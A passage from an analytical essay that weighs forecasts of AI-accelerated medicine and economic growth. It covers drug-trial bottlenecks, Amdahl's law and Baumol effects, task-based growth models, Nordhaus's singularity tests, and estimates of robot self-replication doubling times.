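He has since become bolder. On the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, he again said that AI working with leading scientists could make medicine advance ten times as fast (凤凰网科技, *Anthropic CEO预言：癌症、心脏病等或在10年内成为历史*, 2026). In September 2026, after Anthropic's model Claude found a molecular machine that may offer a new way to edit genes, he said AI could help cure most diseases within 5 to 10 years (Mion, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, 2026). In November, he predicted in a video for investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart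 disease and mental illness would become "relics of the past" in under ten years (quoted in Reece, *Disease relics*, 2026).

The dates fit the essay, where he said sufficiently powerful AI might arrive in 2026. But he no longer includes the exceptions he made in 2024, when he expected some rare cancers to persist and thought existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse.

Dave Ricks, the head of Eli Lilly, called the vision of AI defeating cancer within ten years appealing but unlikely, because biology still has large gaps and randomized trials in people set the pace (IT之家, *礼来CEO回应“AI十年内攻克癌症”*, 2026). A new drug typically spends seven years in human testing, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarized in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). On that schedule, a cure that reaches patients by late 2036 has to enter trials by about 2029, with no time for a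 second attempt if it fails. Most of the disagreement comes from the gap between those seven years and Amodei's assumption that a drug which works very well could take about one year from start to finish.

### Where a computer can check the answer

In mathematics and programming, e can be tiny. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The system attempted millions of problems and learned from the proofs that passed. The chips were the only physical limit on the speed of this loop. Together with a second system for geometry, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, though some took up to three days. In 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of six within the contest's time limit. By late 2026, AI systems had proved famous conjectures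 that had been open for decades.

Programming has advanced almost as fast for a similar reason. An AI agent can run its code, read the error message and try again within minutes. Agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

The next table shows how many tests a researcher could run in a year if thinking took no time and each test depended on the last. The durations are only illustrative.

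| What the researcher tests | Time per test | Rounds per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A formal proof | 1 minute | 525,600 |
| A change to a program | 10 minutes | 52,560 |
| A new mixture made by a robot | 1 day | 365 |
| An effect on cultured cells | 2 weeks | 26 |
| An effect on mice | 3 months | 4 |
| An effect on patients | 1 year | 1 |

In the fields at the top of the table, the speed of thinking is the main limit, so the research form's second premise is close to true. Rapid progress in those fields is therefore weak evidence about how fast the fields at the bottom will progress. Even software has some slow tests. A computer can check that a program returns the right numbers, but it takes months of use to learn whether the program makes a hospital work better.

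### Self-driving laboratories

Chemistry and materials science fall in the middle. Researchers there have tried to shorten the time between experiments with self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses each experiment based on earlier results and robots carry it out.

In 2025 a group at MIT described a system called CRESt that examined more than 900 chemical recipes and ran 3,500 electrochemical tests in three months, or nearly 40 a day. It found a fuel-cell catalyst made of eight elements that delivered 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. Palladium is expensive, so part of the gain came from using less of it. The same year, a group at North Carolina State University used a system that continuously varied a mixture as it flowed through a tube and measured it every half second. This yielded at least ten times as much data as waiting for each reaction to finish. Kelly's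 critic had this kind of faster instrument in mind.

In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a larger test, in which the language model GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory that makes proteins without living cells. Over six rounds, the laboratory tried more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of making a test protein by 40%, from $698 a gram to $422. Running thousands of tests in parallel each round let the model finish in months what might have taken human chemists years. Still, that 40% cut took more than 36,000 experiments. The starting point was already the best that experts had achieved, so easy gains were probably scarce.

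A laboratory that works around the clock can also produce claims faster than experts can check them, and mistaken ones then mislead whoever builds on them. In 2023, researchers at the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its robots had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days. Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They argued that in many cases the software had identified an ordered crystal when the sample was more likely a known material in which different atoms share the same positions. The A-Lab's researchers defended their main result, that a robot could make compounds a computer had proposed. Better analysis software should help, so these errors look more like a temporary weakness than a fixed limit.

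All of these systems got results quickly. Researchers can measure a catalyst's activity within minutes, but a fuel cell maker also has to know whether the catalyst will last for years.

### Cheaper genomes and more expensive drugs

Genome sequencing provides a long test in medicine of what happens when one part of research speeds up. The US National Human Genome Research Institute put the cost of sequencing a human genome at about $95 million in September 2001 and $525 in May 2022, a 180,000-fold fall. The cost halved about every 14 months.

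Over a longer period, however, drugs became more expensive to develop. Jack Scannell and colleagues found in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, falling around 80-fold by 2010. They called this Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. Works in Progress' *Artificial intelligence is transforming how we discover and develop new medicines* links the trend to limited understanding of human biology and the difficulty of taking good measurements inside a living brain or heart without doing harm.

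Scannell and colleagues gave other reasons too. New drugs have to improve on the good old ones, which are now cheap, and regulators have become more cautious. But the trend still counts against the idea that more experiments mean more cures. Research became less productive even though new methods in the 1980s and 1990s let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year, and robots screened them by the million.

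A later analysis by Scannell and Jim Bosley offers an explanation. The most important factor is how well a laboratory test predicts the result in patients. Raising the correlation between the two by 0.1, say from 0.5 to 0.6, can help more than screening ten or even a hundred times as many compounds. A fast test that predicts badly mostly produces failures sooner. This supports Amodei's case as well as Kelly's, because devising a more predictive test takes good thinking. The decline in productivity stopped around 2010 and has partly reversed, which some analysts attribute to better genetic evidence about which targets matter.

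AI has not yet removed the main obstacle in drug development, which is that most drugs fail in phase 2, when a company first tests whether a drug works in a substantial number of patients. Historically, only about 29% of drugs get through this phase. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports on a review in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery that calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". AI has become good at finding candidate drugs, but they run into the same trouble in phase 2 as other drugs. Venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, and very few of the resulting medicines have got past phase 2. Because drugs take so long to test, this record mostly reflects the AI of several years ago.

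### Rentosertib

The drug that has gone furthest is Insilico Medicine's rentosertib. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. One of Insilico's AI systems identified the protein TNIK as a target, and another designed a molecule to block it. According to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, the company had its candidate in 18 months.

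The table compares the drug's progress with a well-known 2010 estimate of typical times by Steven Paul and colleagues at Eli Lilly.

| Stage | Dates for rentosertib | Time taken | Typical time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of target to drug candidate | mid-2019 to February 2021 | 1.5 years | 4.5 years |
| Candidate to start of phase 2 | February 2021 to April 2023 | 2.2 years | 2.5 years |
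| Start of phase 2 to start of phase 3 | April 2023 to September 2026 | 3.4 years | 2.5 years |
| Start of phase 3 to approval | September 2026 to 2029 or 2030 (expected) | 3–4 years | 4 years |
| Total | | 10–11 years | 13.5 years |

Only the first stage became much shorter, taking a third of the usual time. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says in Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026) that once a candidate drug has been chosen, "you're moving with the speed of traffic." Even if everything goes well, the whole programme will be at most a quarter shorter than normal.

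The early results are promising. In the phase 2a trial, patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*. One group had 18 patients and the other had 17, so chance could account for much of the difference. Insilico Medicine (2026) treated the first patient in the phase 3 trial on 9 September. That trial will follow about 320 patients for 52 weeks.

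Much of the time after 2021 went to things other than thinking and biology. Each patient in phase 2a took the drug for only 12 weeks, but the first results came about 19 months after the trial launched. Phase 3 began another 22 months later, although Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico chose to skip a larger phase 2b trial in China. Companies spend such periods finding hospitals and patients, negotiating with regulators and raising money. Kelly's argument about the slow metabolism of cells does not apply to these tasks, so much of the delay could in principle be eliminated.

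### A ten-year programme

Suppose a research programme takes ten years, two of them for thinking and eight for trials. If AI makes the thinking instant, the programme takes eight years and runs 1.25 times as fast. If AI also halves the trials needed, it takes four years and runs 2.5 times as fast. Amodei's tenfold gain requires the whole programme to take one year, so even with instant thinking, the trials would have to take one year instead of eight.

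| Change | One programme | Ten in sequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 years | 100 years |
| Instant thinking | 8 years | 80 years |
| Instant thinking and half the trials | 4 years | 40 years |
| Instant thinking and one year of trials | 1 year | 10 years |

The last column treats a century of medicine as ten programmes, each of which needs the results of the one before, but much research doesn't depend on earlier results in this way. If AI let companies start ten times as many independent programmes every year, eight years later ten times as many would finish every year, even though no single drug had arrived much sooner. This is the best defence of Amodei's estimate, and he makes a version of it when he says that massive parallel work may be possible despite a fixed delay. However, running that many programmes would require about ten times as many trial patients, doctors and hospital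 sites, and medicine would see little of the benefit for the first eight years.

Halving the trials seems feasible. Nordqvist (2026), in *How AI is changing the pharmaceutical industry*, describes a review of ways in which AI could recruit participants and help researchers decide sooner whether a treatment deserves more testing, though its authors stress that these savings still need proof. Better drugs would save more. In a standard trial that compares average results in two groups, the number of patients needed in each is roughly

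n = 16(σ/δ)²

where δ is the drug's effect and σ is the usual variation between patients. If the effect is a fifth of the variation, each group needs 400 patients. If it is four-fifths, 25 are enough. Amodei is right that many trials are huge because most drugs barely work.

The Covid vaccines show how fast a trial can go. Moderna settled on its design within two days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorized the vaccine that December. Amodei thinks two months of testing would have been enough. But the difference between the vaccine and placebo groups became obvious quickly because the vaccine worked very well and volunteers were catching the virus so fast. In a slow disease, a more effective drug reduces the number of patients a trial needs more than it reduces the wait for results. Someone who takes a pill at 50 to prevent Alzheimer's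 may not learn for 20 years whether it worked.

The way around this is a biomarker, such as a protein in the blood, that changes long before symptoms appear. Amodei guesses that reliable biomarkers are what research on ageing most needs. Researchers can look for them without waiting, because some studies have stored blood from hundreds of thousands of people whose later health is now on record. They would still have to show that a drug which improves the marker also prevents the disease. For the first drug of a new kind, they would have to follow patients until some would have fallen ill without the drug.

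## How slow steps limit the growth of the whole economy

Faster thinking can speed up a drug programme only so much, because the trials are still slow. An economy combines millions of fast and slow steps. When machines speed up some of them, how much total output rises depends on how much slow work remains and how easily people can replace slow steps with more of the fast ones.

### Amdahl's law

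In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that part of a typical program has to run one step at a time, so extra processors speed up only the rest. Suppose a share p of a job becomes s times faster. The job used to take one unit of time and now takes (1 − p) + p/s, so the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 90% of the work becomes 1,000 times faster, the job takes 0.1 + 0.0009 = 0.1009 of the original time, so it runs about 9.9 times as fast. Making that 90% a million times faster raises the overall speedup only to about 10, because the other 10% still takes as long as before. Speeding up another 9% of the work would help far more. If 99% of the work becomes 1,000 times faster, the job runs about 91 times as fast.

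The law treats the list of steps as fixed, which is reasonable for a program. But in an economy, people can buy more of what has become cheap, and workers can move to the steps that are still slow.

### Why a fast sector can shrink

A string quartet still needs four players and half an hour to perform a piece by Mozart, as it did two centuries ago, while a car worker produces far more than in the past. Musicians' pay still has to rise roughly in line with other wages, or they would find other work, so concerts become more expensive relative to cars. William Baumol and William Bowen described this in the 1960s, and economists call it Baumol's cost disease. If people keep buying concerts, health care and schooling as they become more expensive, a growing share of spending goes to the sectors that improve slowly, and the growth rate of the whole economy falls towards the rate of those sectors.

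Whether this happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which the ratio of two quantities changes when their relative price changes by 1%. The table shows what happens when a fast sector's product becomes ten times cheaper relative to a slow sector's.

| Elasticity (σ) | Relative quantity bought | Relative spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 2 times as much | one-fifth |
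| 0.5 | 3.2 times | one-third |
| 1 | 10 times | unchanged |
| 2 | 100 times | 10 times as much |

If the elasticity is below 1, people buy more of a product as it gets cheaper, but not enough to offset the lower price, so its share of spending falls. Total growth is roughly the average of the sectors' growth rates, weighted by spending. A sector that takes 3% of spending and improves 40% a year adds 1.2 percentage points to growth. If its share drops to 1%, it adds only 0.4 points, even if it improves as fast as before. If the elasticity is above 1, the fast sector comes to dominate spending, and total growth moves towards that sector's rate.

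Computers have so far behaved like a product with a low elasticity. The number of transistors on a chip rose about 50-million-fold over roughly half a century. Yet *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the share of American business income earned by computers, which rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, has since fallen to 3.0%.

### An economy made of tasks

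In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the same reasoning to automation. In their model, producing anything requires many tasks, and doing more of one does little to make up for doing less of another, so σ is below 1. People or machines can do the automated tasks, but only people can do the rest.

Automation then has two opposite effects on the share of income that goes to machines. Machines do more tasks, which raises their share, but what they produce becomes plentiful and cheap, which lowers it. Meanwhile the same number of workers concentrate on fewer tasks, so each remaining task gets more labour. If machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining human tasks every year, output per person eventually grows at

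x / (1 − σ)

With x at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, growth is 2.4% a year, and it stays there even as the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero. This may be one reason long-run growth has been so steady. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), American income per person has grown about 2% a year since 1870, and electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the computer did not change the long-run rate. The model allows explosive growth only if machines take over every task, including those in research.

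### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked whether economic data showed such an explosion coming. This section uses the results of the 2017 draft, which a journal published in 2021. Nordhaus defined a singularity as growth above 20% a year and looked first at consumer spending. Across 89 categories of American spending since 1929, those whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, whereas a singularity would require them to gain share. The loss slowed total growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Six categories linked to information technology did gain share as their prices fell, though without a consistent pattern.

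He then applied six tests to production.

| Question | Finding | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can capital easily replace labour (σ above 1)? | σ is close to 1, and the data cannot show which side it is on | Ambiguous |
| Is productivity growth speeding up? | It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Failed |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Up almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Passed |
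| Is capital growing ever faster relative to output? | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Failed |
| Is information capital a rising share of all capital? | Yes, mostly software and other intellectual property | Passed |
| Do official statistics hide faster growth? | No broad acceleration outside information technology | Failed |

Even the two tests that support a singularity suggest it is far away. In Nordhaus's simulations, growth reaches 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. If capital's share keeps rising as it has since 2000, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. The trend in information capital implies a date more than a century away.

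These tests are good evidence that no singularity had begun by 2014 but much weaker evidence about 2040. Nordhaus extended the trends in straight lines, but growth in his own simulation accelerates sharply. With σ at 1.25 and capital improving 10% a year, growth takes about 70 years to become explosive, so the economy would look fairly normal in the early decades. The tests also measure how well past machines replaced workers, which may understate the effect of machines that replace them entirely. Nordhaus notes that cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but cutting it from one to none removes the limit on output per pilot.

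Later figures barely change the conclusion. In Jones and Tonetti's data, capital's share of private business income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. At that pace, it would reach 80% around 2120. The falling income share of computers is also evidence against a singularity. But both series mostly predate the boom in AI data centres, which has probably raised the share of information capital.

### Growth paths with weak links

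Jones and Tonetti build on the 2019 task model and call the slow tasks "weak links". They set σ at 0.3, so total output can never exceed what the scarcest task allows. Their simplest calculation asks what would happen if some tasks became infinitely productive overnight and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share v of spending, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − v))^(σ/(1 − σ))

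When σ is 0.5 the exponent is 1, and the formula gives the same limit as Amdahl's law.

| Tasks made infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive work (33%) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 90% of the economy | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

The size of this limit depends on σ, which nobody has measured for AI. Jones and Tonetti take their value from studies of how capital replaces labour, many of which find 0.3 to 0.7. A later article by Jones suggests a tighter limit. According to Conversable Economist, it estimates that replacing half of all inputs would raise output by 19%, which implies a σ of about 0.2.

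To project growth over time, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly machines had taken over tasks in the past. They asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks and estimate how far each had been automated in each decade. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. These figures imply that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, and that at least 87% of productivity growth after 1950 would not have happened if automation had stopped that year. However, the results are sensitive to errors in ChatGPT's estimates. If the true pace of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the minimum advantage of machines falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

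In the first scenario, AI continues this pattern. Growth rises slowly from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would have been on the old trend. For the next 75 years, it makes little difference whether machines will eventually do every task or people will always do 3% of them.

In the second scenario, machines in every industry improve as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. A May 2026 version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) calls this scenario "Moore's Law Everywhere", and growth in that version reaches 13% by 2040.

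Despite its name, the scenario is much milder than the same-rate form of the assumption. Measured as continuous rates, machines in the scenario improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than workers, while transistor counts rose about 36% a year (44% compounded). Even so, the scenario starts with growth of more than 4% a year, about twice the American trend, so it works better as a thought experiment than as a forecast. It suggests that even if physical technology improved a quarter as fast as chips, the economy would still take decades to explode.

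Jones and Tonetti's results are more reliable on this slowness than on long-run growth. In their model, a single number, Φ, measures how strongly growth feeds on itself, and growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Φ is about 2 in the second scenario and 0.95 in the first. With population growing 1% a year, a Φ of 0.95 leads to growth of 19% a year in the very long run, and a Φ of 0.90 to 9%. Small errors in estimating Φ from past data can therefore greatly change the long-run prediction.

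### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the arguments on both sides in *Explosive growth from AI automation* and reached a more favourable view. They define explosive growth as world output rising at least 30% above its previous peak in a single year. They consider this about as likely as not (33 to 66% on their scale) if AI that can do most or all human work arrives this century.

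A central argument for explosive growth is that labour is the one major input that people cannot produce by investing more. A company can order another lathe but not another machinist. If AI can do a machinist's job, investment adds workers as well as machines, and together they produce more output, which pays for more investment. Standard growth models then predict explosive growth under a wide range of assumptions.

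A simple version of the calculation shows how much the price of an AI worker matters. Without any new technology, growth exceeds 30% a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where c is the cost of the equipment that replaces one worker and s is now the share of output that the economy invests. From a rough estimate of the computing done by a human brain, Erdil and Besiroglu put c at $15,000, so investing 20% of output would be enough. But that pays only for chips. They mention that an advanced industrial robot costs around $100,000. If every AI worker needed such a body, c would be $115,000, and the economy would have to invest 83% of its output. Mass production should make robots much cheaper, and many jobs don't need one. Still, the result depends more on the price of the robot than on the price of the computing.

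Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate what happens if a fraction f of tasks resists automation. With σ at one-third and f at 5%, output rises 89-fold, compared with 4.5-fold under Jones and Tonetti's formula. The first figure is exactly 1/f, or 20, times the second because Erdil and Besiroglu let all the workers and equipment freed by automation move to the remaining 5% of tasks, while Jones and Tonetti's one-off calculation leaves them where they are. The lower figure is more realistic in the first year after a breakthrough, since an accountant cannot immediately start work as an electrician, but over twenty years people can retrain. If 25% of tasks resist automation, output rises only eightfold even after everyone has moved. Spread over ten years, that is growth of 23% a year, which is short of explosive.

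The review examines nine objections and rates none of them more than "unlikely" (10 to 33%) to prevent explosive growth. Regulation could delay it, but countries would have strong reasons to break any agreement. Land and energy would eventually run out, but cities and other built-up land cover only about 1.5% of habitable land, and sunlight supplies about a thousand times the energy people use. Growing a hundredfold at 30% a year takes less than 18 years, so even a limit at that level would come too late to prevent explosive growth. The need to build factories and other capital is a stronger objection. China sustained growth of about 10% a year, with a peak of about 15%, so explosive growth would require building twice as fast as the best precedent.

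Another objection is that automation may be slow, especially for physical tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that each remaining task becomes more valuable as the others get cheap, so even a steady pace of automation produces slow growth first and very fast growth at the end. Jones and Tonetti's model shows the same pattern. Jones writes that growth will speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. The two pairs of economists therefore disagree more about how long it will take to reach the final stage than about the stage itself.

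More recent models still have to make an assumption about bottlenecks. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and they get a singularity within six years. But the basic version of this kind of model sets σ at exactly 1, so slow tasks cannot hold the others back, according to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column in World Commerce Review. The column argues that fast enough automation could outrun the bottlenecks, though the effect might take decades to appear in an economy near the threshold.

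### Slow adoption

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the debate about when AI will be able to do a task. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and adoption, when people and organizations change how they work. They argue that adoption will take decades and limits how fast AI can change the economy. Hospitals, banks and power companies cannot use a system until they know when it fails, and they learn this slowly because mistakes can do serious harm.

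Electricity is a precedent for slow steps limiting the growth of a whole economy. Factory owners who replaced a big steam engine with a big electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as a power source in the American economy until 1920. Electric light and the personal computer each took about 30 years to reach half of households.

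Some of the evidence from 2026 fits this view. In his May talk, Jones pointed out that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals in 2016 to stop training radiologists, yet there are now more radiologists and they earn more, because their job involves much more than reading scans. He also said that self-driving cars were still spreading more than 20 years after they completed a desert race in 2005.

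Programming suggests that AI could be adopted faster than electricity was. OpenAI's researchers rapidly increased their spending on coding agents in 2026. A programmer can start using an agent in an afternoon, without rebuilding an office. An AI worker that uses the same email and software as its human colleagues might avoid much of the reorganization that electricity required, and new companies can organize themselves around AI from the start.

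Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest where adoption means replacing equipment or where mistakes can kill people. A steel mill may run for decades before its owner has a reason to rebuild it. Physical technology can still spread quickly when buyers need little permission and can see the benefit, as rooftop solar did in Pakistan.

### Physical labour and construction

Much of the disagreement about growth is about whether machines will soon do physical work. Jones and Tonetti list rewiring a renovated building among the tasks that people seem likely to keep doing for at least several decades. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general physical labour as well as a typical person by about 2030, and the economy to be growing at least 30% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor thinks the timing of those robots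 explains nearly all of the disagreement. Epoch AI's growth model, *GATE* (2025), includes bottlenecks and the cost of expanding industry quickly, but it cannot settle this question because it does not distinguish manual from cognitive tasks.

Research also requires physical work. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Erdil and Matthew Barnett examined 14 typical tasks of a medical scientist and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only six. They also estimate that formal research accounts for about 0.4 percentage points of the 1.9% annual growth in American labour productivity since 1988. About half of the growth came from giving each worker more equipment. If AI made research contribute ten times as much, productivity would grow about 5.5% a year, before counting any extra investment that the new technology attracted. That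 would be extraordinary by historical standards, but far below 30%. Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI will transform the economy mainly by doing ordinary work.

Construction is a slow step that has been especially hard to speed up. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found in 2023 that value added per American construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970, while computing became millions of times cheaper over the same period. Part of the decline may reflect poor measurement, and part may come from rules about what people can build. Robots would not change those rules.

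Suppose that machines nevertheless learn to do all human work, physical and cognitive, at no cost. Labour receives about two-thirds of income, so with today's buildings and equipment, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a one-off gain of 1.6 times if σ is 0.3 and 3 times if it is 0.5. After that, output can grow only as fast as the stock of buildings and equipment:

growth = (share of output invested) × (output per unit of capital) − (wear)

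Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20% of output, that a dollar of capital yields 40 cents of output a year, and that 5% of capital wears out each year. The economy then grows by 3% a year. If free labour multiplies output per unit of capital by 1.6 to 3, growth rises to between 8 and 19%. Investing 40% of output, as China has done, would raise growth to between 21 and 43%.

Building time lowers these figures even if there are enough workers. With a two-year wait between paying for a factory and using it, the 43% falls to about 24%, because the factories that open each year are the ones the economy could afford two years earlier. Robots might build faster, and better designs could get more output from each dollar of capital. The forum post *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* argues that much specialized equipment is expensive mainly because of the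 skilled labour needed to make it, and that a solar panel takes about a year to generate the energy used in making it. The economist Damon Binder likewise argues that a few unautomated tasks would delay growth only briefly. Both arguments assume that machines can do nearly all the work of making more machines.

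## Robots that build robots

According to the replication form, if machines did all the work of making more machines, physical industry could grow explosively even with today's technology. Altman gave no doubling time for his self-building robots. Others have since estimated one and debated whether AI will be able to run the robots.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note for the think tank Forethought, describes a feedback loop in which automated factories build more and better automated factories. Davidson and Hadshar call the note rough and say they are not very confident in its methods.

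Davidson and Hadshar expect the loop to begin with human workers. In the stage they call AI-directed human labour, workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI can advise each of them in real time, while AI also plans whole factories and building sites. They allow a factor of 2 for better workers, 3 for better-run firms and 2 for office workers who move into manual jobs. Together these raise physical output about tenfold, which the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* says could happen within a few years. The tenfold estimate looks too high, because workers also need machines and materials. Survey data later in this section imply that running every American plant around the clock would only about double its output, so better management would have to supply the other factor of five from the same equipment.

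Robots then replace the workers. A network of factories makes parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so the network reproduces without any single robot having to copy itself. The last stage Davidson and Hadshar describe is nanotechnology of the kind Drexler proposed, which nobody has yet built.

They expect this to start later than the rapid improvement of AI software, because physical tasks are more varied and companies have far less data on how people perform them. They also expect it to run more slowly. The computing that a dollar buys doubles about every two years and algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robots probably take one to four years to double. A company that has trained an AI system can run millions of copies at once, but a company with a perfect humanoid robot would need years to build its first million.

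### How long the first doubling takes

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways, one of which compares what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings (the note prints "bn" for both). If all that output were new equipment, the stock would double in about two years. They think AI managers could make the factories two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

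The other estimate starts from a single humanoid robot. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours, twice as well, would earn $240,000, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But the price of a robot includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, and a robot population that doubles every five months constantly needs new factories. Including the cost of those factories lengthens the estimated doubling time to one or two years, and cheap AI labour shortens it to about one year.

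The second method is weaker, as Davidson and Hadshar accept, because it values a robot's work at today's wages, which would fall as robots multiplied. They also give a less definite estimate than the headline figure elsewhere in the note, where they conclude that the first doublings are likely to take "a few years".

### Learning rates

Later doublings should be faster if robots become cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy data on how many times robot production has to double before cost halves, so they collected figures for other fields.

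| Field | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
| --- | --- |
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |
| The whole economy | 3 |
| Robots, according to ARK Invest | 1 |
| Moore's law | 0.2 |

Moore's law is the outlier, partly because its figure counts cumulative research spending, as do those for agriculture and the whole economy, while most of the others count units produced. ARK Invest, an investment firm, does not publish the data behind its figure for robots. Davidson and Hadshar settle on a range of one to five doublings. Rockets and solar panels, with learning rates of about 20%, need about three doublings.

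Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles whenever cost halves. Ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, would then take 5.8 years if cost halves every five doublings, 4.4 years if it halves every three, and two years if it halves every time. If cost never fell, they would take ten years. The argument therefore holds even if robot costs fall with experience as slowly as costs do in most of industry. With the figure for Moore's law, the last nine doublings would take a total of 12 days, which is implausibly fast for factories and a good reason not to apply that figure to them.

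Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks, though both animals have brains and can move about. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10¹⁴ humanoids, about a billion times the number made so far, which would leave room for a lot of learning from production. But they warn that a single type of equipment with a poor learning rate could hold back the rest. Their rule also assumes that a cheaper factory takes less time to build.

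### An economy with one good

An expanded version of the previous section's growth formula shows where a doubling time of a year or two comes from. Suppose an economy makes only one good, a general-purpose machine, and robots do all the work. Each dollar's worth of machines produces a dollar's worth of new goods a year. Of this, 45 cents is used up as materials and energy, and 7 cents replaces machines that wear out. The remaining 48 cents adds to the stock. If nobody consumes anything, the growth rate is

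g = x(1 − a) − δ = 1 × (1 − 0.45) − 0.07 = 0.48

Here x is yearly output per dollar of machines, a is the share of output used up in production and δ is wear. At a continuous rate of 48% a year, the stock of machines doubles every 17 months. The numbers are illustrative but roughly in line with American averages.

The real economy has similar machines but grows much more slowly. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, according to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). Building machines much faster would be pointless today because nobody would be available to run them.

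As before, building time slows growth. If new machines start work T years after someone makes them, they come from an economy that was smaller by a factor of e^(−gT), so the growth rate has to satisfy

g = x(1 − a)e^(−gT) − δ

| Wait before new machines start work | Continuous growth rate | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48% | 1.4 years |
| 6 months | 38% | 1.8 years |
| 1 year | 33% | 2.1 years |
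| 2 years | 26% | 2.7 years |
| 5 years | 17% | 4.1 years |

Even if everything took five years to build, the economy would still grow faster than China's did at its peak. Construction delays matter much more once growth is fast. If machines became ten times as productive, growth would rise 11-fold with no delay, but only about fourfold with a one-year delay. Davidson and Hadshar's path to doubling times of days therefore requires construction times to fall as much as costs.

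### Binder's calculation

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, did the same calculation for the whole American economy. He assumes no new technology except artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.

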